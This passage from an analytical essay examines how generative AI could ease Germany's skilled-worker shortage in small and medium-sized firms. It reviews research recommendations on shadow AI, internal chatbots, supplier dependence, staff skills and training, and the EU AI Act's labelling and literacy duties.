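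Pfeiffer, who holds a chair in technology, work and society at Erlangen-Nürnberg, objects that Germany lacks people in care, construction, hospitality and the skilled trades, and that most of the missing workers are not clerks. Robots won't soon help patients into compression stockings, carry drinks through a crowded bar or lay cables in an old building. AI also creates work, because people have to prepare the data, connect the systems, settle legal questions and check the results. She argues that part of the shortage has causes that software can't remove, such as the many school leavers who never start vocational training and the poor integration of immigrants into the labour market.

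The best reply builds on Pfeiffer's concession that nurses, cooks and builders would be glad of help with documentation, menu planning or surveying a site. AI could ease the shortage of electricians without replacing any of them if it cut the time they spend on paperwork.

Schneider, Brink and colleagues (2026), in *Chancen künstlicher Intelligenz für die Deckung des Fachkräftebedarfs im Mittelstand*, found that the seven medium-sized companies they studied used AI to relieve their staff and did not cut jobs. The companies were two manufacturers, two tax consultancies, a joinery, a painting business and a refrigeration and air-conditioning firm. The refrigeration firm uses AI to plan routes and answer the telephone. The joinery uses it to generate pictures of what customers want, which shortens consultations and leaves more time for making furniture. At the painting business, a robot primes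 large surfaces, so some physical work can also be automated if it is uniform enough.

This evidence is encouraging but thin. Schneider and colleagues found the companies through contacts from their expert interviews, which favours firms keen on AI, and relied on what the interviewees told them. They also warn that the relief may not last, because as AI changes jobs more deeply, companies will need people with scarce skills, and small firms will have to compete for them with large firms that pay better. In tax consultancies, AI is already taking over tasks from trained assistants, which reduces how many staff a firm needs.

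As a rough calculation, if a tradesperson spends five of 40 hours a week on paperwork and AI saves 40% of that time, the gain is two hours. A firm with 20 such workers gains 40 hours a week, the equivalent of one more full-time worker. Most owners who have been looking for an electrician for a year would welcome that. But it won't close a large staffing gap, and a clerk whose job has disappeared can't fill the rest without retraining.

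## Advice to employers and policymakers

Bauer is not known to have advised companies or governments on language models since 2023. The closest he has come to advising companies is an interview with Plattform Lernende Systeme, probably from before ChatGPT, in which he wanted employees to understand an AI system well enough to challenge its decisions. He also wanted more latitude in labour rules, but for scientists' work rather than for AI.

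His colleagues have written far more advice, some of it in publications that Bauer co-edited. In *Gestaltungsempfehlungen für die Arbeit von KI-Fachkräften*, Bienzeisler, von Keudell and Funder (2023) recommended ways to organise the work of AI specialists. The 2023 Mittelstand study by Kintz and colleagues covered companies as a whole and made six recommendations for business and three for research, politics and society.

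### Permission and a first project

Kintz and colleagues assumed that employees were already using tools such as ChatGPT without asking, because they are easy to use and some are free. They advised companies against blocking every tool they haven't yet approved. Some staff will keep using a banned tool because it is still useful, but on private phones and laptops, where the company can't see what they enter. Employees' use of unapproved AI tools is called shadow AI. Someone who pastes a customer's contract into a private account may not know that the provider can process or reuse it. The company should therefore choose tools itself, set rules for them and encourage staff to try them on tasks where a mistake does little harm.

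The argument is plausible, but it rests on the judgement of the interviewees and researchers rather than on a comparison of companies with and without a ban. It also holds only if the approved tool is about as good as the one on the employee's phone. Otherwise, the company will probably get shadow AI even if it forbids other tools.

Kintz and colleagues recommended an internal project as the first real one, such as a chatbot for company knowledge, because customers won't notice if it works badly. Meanwhile, companies could use ChatGPT for social media posts. Those are public, but they contain no confidential data and somebody can read them before they go out.

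Suppose a machine builder with 200 employees wants a chatbot that answers questions about travel expenses, IT problems and the maintenance of its machines. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation. A program searches the company's documents for passages that fit the question, and a language model receives the question and these passages and writes a short answer. The table applies the study's main selection criteria to this invented company.

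| Criterion | Travel and IT questions | Maintenance questions |
|---|---|---|
| Are the data machine-readable? | Yes, on the intranet | Only in part, since the older manuals are on paper |
| Can the company buy the function or build it? | It can buy it | It can buy it, but must prepare the manuals |
| Are the data personal or confidential? | Hardly, if personal files stay out | Yes, they include design details |
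| Should answers be creative or predictable? | Predictable | Predictable |
| How much harm does a wrong answer do? | A rejected expense claim | A damaged machine or an injury |
| Can somebody check the answer? | Yes, against the written rule | Only an experienced technician |

The company should start with travel and IT. Kintz and colleagues did not require a project to meet every criterion or weight the criteria, but the risk of injury is reason enough to leave maintenance for later. Public AI services are suitable only for public data, though a company may be able to process confidential documents on its own system.

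Some of the experts wanted a person to check every result. This is the most awkward criterion, because an employee who asks a chatbot about the travel rules usually doesn't know them. The chatbot should therefore show the passage it used, so that the employee can at least see whether the answer matches it.

Kintz and colleagues listed the internal chatbot among projects for companies that want to develop or adapt AI themselves, so in 2023 it was a difficult first project for a family firm without programmers. By 2026 this had become easier. In an interview for Wirtschaftsförderung Region Stuttgart's *Talente Region Stuttgart* (2026), a magazine for personnel managers, Matthias Peissner of Fraunhofer IAO said that companies can now combine ready-made models with their own data quickly and without an IT department.

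### Company data, company software and suppliers

Kintz and colleagues wanted companies to build applications on their own data as well, since standard office assistants give nobody a lead over competitors. One of the study's mottos was "Digitisation before AI". Twenty years of service reports, for example, could be valuable, but a company that keeps them in ring binders would have to digitise them first.

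This is convincing in the long run. In 2025, however, most German establishments were not using generative AI at all, so a company that uses ordinary tools well may be ahead of its competitors for some years. Building a model is also risky, because one trained at great expense may soon be worse than the next general model. Kintz and colleagues saw part of this problem and advised companies to rely on external products at first, to keep their own systems flexible. The best compromise is probably for companies to keep ownership of their data and pay to use an external provider's model.

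Peissner has moved away from the order in the motto. When the magazine asked how small firms without a data or innovation strategy could catch up, he called strategic questions very important but said the most important thing was to start. A firm finds out soonest which data, infrastructure and skills it lacks by running a practical project. This is partly a change of emphasis, since the experts of 2023 had also wanted companies to begin "now at the latest". But it is better advice for small firms. The machine builder, for example, doesn't need to digitise every manual before using AI to answer questions about travel expenses.

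Peissner, whose team has helped more than 300 medium-sized companies get started, also said that waiting was no longer an option. That is too strong for some companies. A joinery that waits another year will lose little and can start with better tools, but a translation agency that waits may lose its customers.

Companies that build on somebody else's model become dependent on its supplier. Kintz and colleagues worried mainly that prices could change, especially as most language models were not yet profitable to run, and that a model's behaviour could change, as researchers had already observed with ChatGPT. A program that sorted orders correctly in March might make mistakes in June even though the company had changed nothing. Kintz and colleagues advised companies to use or test several systems from different suppliers, including some from different parts of the world.

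For a firm with 80 employees, several contracts mean several sets of data protection rules and several systems to look after. It can get much of the benefit of several contracts more cheaply by keeping its documents in a common format and maintaining a list of test questions with known answers, so that it can try out a replacement within days. Peissner said more recently that many applications don't need a large model and that small, specialised open-source systems are often enough. If the company runs such a model on its own computers, no supplier can change it, but somebody has to keep it running.

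He also recommended that beginners find an independent outside partner who is not tied to one technology. His example was the KI-Fortschrittszentrum, an AI advice centre that he coordinates. He therefore has an interest in recommending it, although the state economics ministry funds the centre and companies pay nothing for its help.

### Prompts, judgement and the purchasing clerk

Kintz and colleagues wanted everyone in a company to have AI literacy, a basic knowledge of what AI can do, where it fails and what risks it brings. They expected generative AI to become part of ordinary office software soon, so people would use it without having decided to. They wanted staff to know that the results are statistical, that unsuitable training data lead to bad results, and that entering the wrong document can break data protection or copyright law. The experts reported that few companies offered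 courses on this in 2023. Most relied on colleagues exchanging tips and on staff teaching themselves.

Beyond these basics, the study described two sets of skills. One is writing good prompts, the instructions a user gives the model. The interviewees thought only optimised prompts would produce satisfactory results, and one called a prompt the "ultimate condensation of a command". This is the most outdated part of the advice, because newer models handle vague requests much better. In 2026, Peissner did not mention prompts and called curiosity and willingness to learn the most important abilities.

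AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves, need different preparation. A course by Fraunhofer IAO (2025) covered both agents and the limits of generative AI. Someone who gives an agent a task has to decide what it may do alone, for example whether it may send an order or only prepare one. Kintz and colleagues had already asked a similar question in their list for company rules, namely how much freedom of action an AI application has.

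The other set of skills is the expertise to understand the model's results and judge whether they are correct and good enough. This has become more important as the models have improved, because their remaining mistakes are harder to spot. Kintz and colleagues used the example of the purchasing clerk, whose job they expected to get harder. The clerk checks invoices, places orders, maintains master data, answers suppliers and writes reports, and generative AI can help with many of these tasks. The researchers rated seven skills on a scale up to three, for the job today and with generative AI. Knowledge of the company's processes remains essential, while adaptability and the ability to question results become more important.

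Suppose the AI summarises three offers for a metal part and recommends the cheapest. Even if the summary is correct, the clerk may have to reject the recommendation because that supplier delivered late twice last year or because the price excludes the tool for making the part. The model can't take the late deliveries into account if nobody has recorded them.

Even experts may not check AI output closely. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *KI in Unternehmen* (2025), a paper on company culture, cites user research finding that people who work with generative AI spend less time on their own ideas and tend to think less critically. Employers who want output checked properly have to allow time for it, and could perhaps insert a known mistake now and then to see whether anyone notices.

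### How beginners could still gain experience

In the study's chapter on employment, the experts expected long experience to lose value, but in the chapter on skills, Kintz and colleagues wrote that people can't sensibly judge AI results without deep knowledge and experience of the field. Both can be true for a few years, since a beginner with AI may write a better letter than before and still miss a mistake in it. But today's experts developed their judgement by doing the tasks that AI is taking over.

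A new purchasing clerk might once have processed 20 orders a week by hand, or about 900 in a working year. If AI handles 18 of every 20, the clerk sees about 90 a year. Those are the difficult ones, so the clerk may learn more from each, but it is hard to recognise an unusual order without knowing what a normal one looks like.

Bauer has no known reply to this problem. The closest comes from the working group on the future of work that he has co-headed, although it may not be his own view. In *KI für die Fachkräftesicherung nutzen*, Schmidt, Stich and Suchy (2024) argued that AI should let people learn and gain experience as they work, rather than simplify jobs and strip them of skill. Kintz and colleagues similarly wrote that jobs with generative AI can encourage learning if companies design them well.

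One possible way to reach these goals is to let beginners process some orders themselves before they see the AI's version, and then discuss the differences with an experienced colleague. At half an hour each, five orders a week would take two and a half hours of the beginner's time and some of the colleague's. Companies shouldn't put this off for long, because the baby boomers who could explain what the AI got wrong are retiring. Schmidt and colleagues pointed out that these retirees take knowledge with them that their companies have often not recorded.

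An employer who pays for such training may lose the clerk to a competitor who trained nobody. Fewer than 20% of German companies took part in vocational training in 2020, according to Schmidt and colleagues. Companies will probably train too few people on their own, which is a good reason for governments to help.

### What the study asked of policymakers

Kintz and colleagues gave most of the responsibility for lifelong learning to companies and their staff. Employers should organise courses for particular occupations, and employees should expect to keep learning. Existing courses were mainly for specialists and managers aged 30 to 39, with little for low-skilled or temporary workers. The study took this point, and the recommendation to open courses to older employees, from the 2021 paper on AI skills by Elisabeth André and Bauer. That recommendation is one of the few pieces of advice in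 the study that Bauer co-wrote, and it predates ChatGPT. Schmidt and colleagues were more specific about the state's role. They wanted schools to teach AI skills and governments to expand support for small firms, which may soon be unable to afford AI specialists.

The study also called for an open discussion, in companies and in society, of how to deal with productivity gains, but it took no position on who should benefit. The time AI saves can lead to shorter working hours, higher pay, lower prices or more profit, but Plattform Lernende Systeme warned that companies may simply fill it with additional tasks. Peissner wants employers to involve works councils from the beginning, and German law already lets a council call in an expert when it has to assess AI. The best time to discuss the gains is before the software arrives, because afterwards management will already have budgeted for the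 savings.

The most ambitious proposal was a "CERN for AI", a large joint initiative by business and governments at EU level, named after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Kintz and colleagues reported a consensus among their interviewees that it should be set up. They argued that Europe needs its own models because developers' values influence which data they choose and how they want a model to behave, and that training such models costs more than most European companies and research institutes can pay.

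The interviewees were less clear about the size. Some spoke of billions of euros and others of about 1% of the EU's gross domestic product, which was roughly €170 billion in 2023. The real CERN costs its member states a little over a billion Swiss francs a year. A sum in the low billions would pay for a good research institute, while €170 billion might be enough to compete with the American companies for a time. The experts were fairly hopeful about Europe's chances. Of the 33 who rated them, 13 thought an independent European industry for generative AI was likely, 13 partly agreed and seven did not.

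The EU has since chosen a different approach. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* reports that when EU leaders discussed AI in Dublin in November 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe plans seven AI "gigafactories", large computing centres, for about €30 billion. That is a lot by the standard of the experts who spoke of billions, but less than 0.2% of GDP. Xinhua also reports her saying that Europe needs at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty.

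CERN brings researchers together around shared machines and a common programme, while gigafactories supply only the machines, so others must decide how to use them. They do address a real shortage. In a position paper on generative AI, Fraunhofer (2024) described computing power as scarce and asked for terms of access that allow joint research between companies and applied research organisations. Fraunhofer is such an organisation and would benefit, but the point is sound. If a few large developers book most of the capacity, the Mittelstand will gain little from Europe's additional computers.

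Calls for European models have also continued. In 2025 Holger Hanselka, the president of Fraunhofer, called for "sovereign models based on European values" as a safe alternative for companies. For most office work, avoiding dependence on American suppliers is a better reason to want such models than European values. A letter about a late delivery reads much the same whoever trained the model, but a company that depends on an American supplier might be unable to write its letters if the supplier changes its terms.

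### What EU law now requires

Kintz and colleagues gave good advice when they recommended that companies voluntarily label AI-generated content, but they wrongly thought a duty to do so was unlikely. That forecast was doubtful even in 2023, because the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, already included a duty to disclose deepfakes.

Under Article 50 of the Act, providers of generative AI must mark its output in a form that machines can read. Companies that use AI must disclose AI-generated images, sound or video that could pass for real recordings of existing people, places or events. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026)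 that the Digital Omnibus, which amends the Act, came into force on 27 July. The Commission had proposed giving providers of existing systems more time to add the machine-readable marks, but had not proposed changing the duties of companies that use AI.

Most of the study's quick projects need no label under these rules. An advertisement for a pump is not a matter of public interest, and a generated drawing of a gearwheel would not deceive anyone. But Kintz and colleagues also suggested replacing stock photographs with generated images, and a realistic image of the company's own factory showing a scene that never took place would probably need a label.

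AI literacy became a legal requirement in February 2025. Fraunhofer FIT's *KI-Kompetenzen stärken* (2025), a press release from another Fraunhofer institute, told companies that they now had to train all employees who come into contact with AI systems, and advertised an assessment and training programme. Article 4 required less than that. Companies had to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, taking into account what people already know and what they use AI for, but they did not have to provide courses. The Commission then proposed to use the Omnibus to relieve companies of this duty and have governments encourage training instead. Employers should therefore check the amended article before they buy a course based on the 2025 press release. The study recommends training because people who understand the tools make fewer mistakes with them, and that reason holds whatever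 the law requires.

The Act's strictest duties depend largely on what a company uses AI for, as some of the experts had wanted. Under a draft that Kintz and colleagues described, any general system that could be used for a risky purpose would have had to meet the full requirements. In the final Act, a chatbot for travel expenses is not high-risk, but software that filters job applications is. Wirtschaftsförderung Region Stuttgart listed matching applicants to jobs, along with writing job advertisements, among the ways generative AI already makes everyday work easier. The Omnibus postponed the duties for such recruitment software to 2 December 2027, which gives a company that introduces it now a year to prepare.
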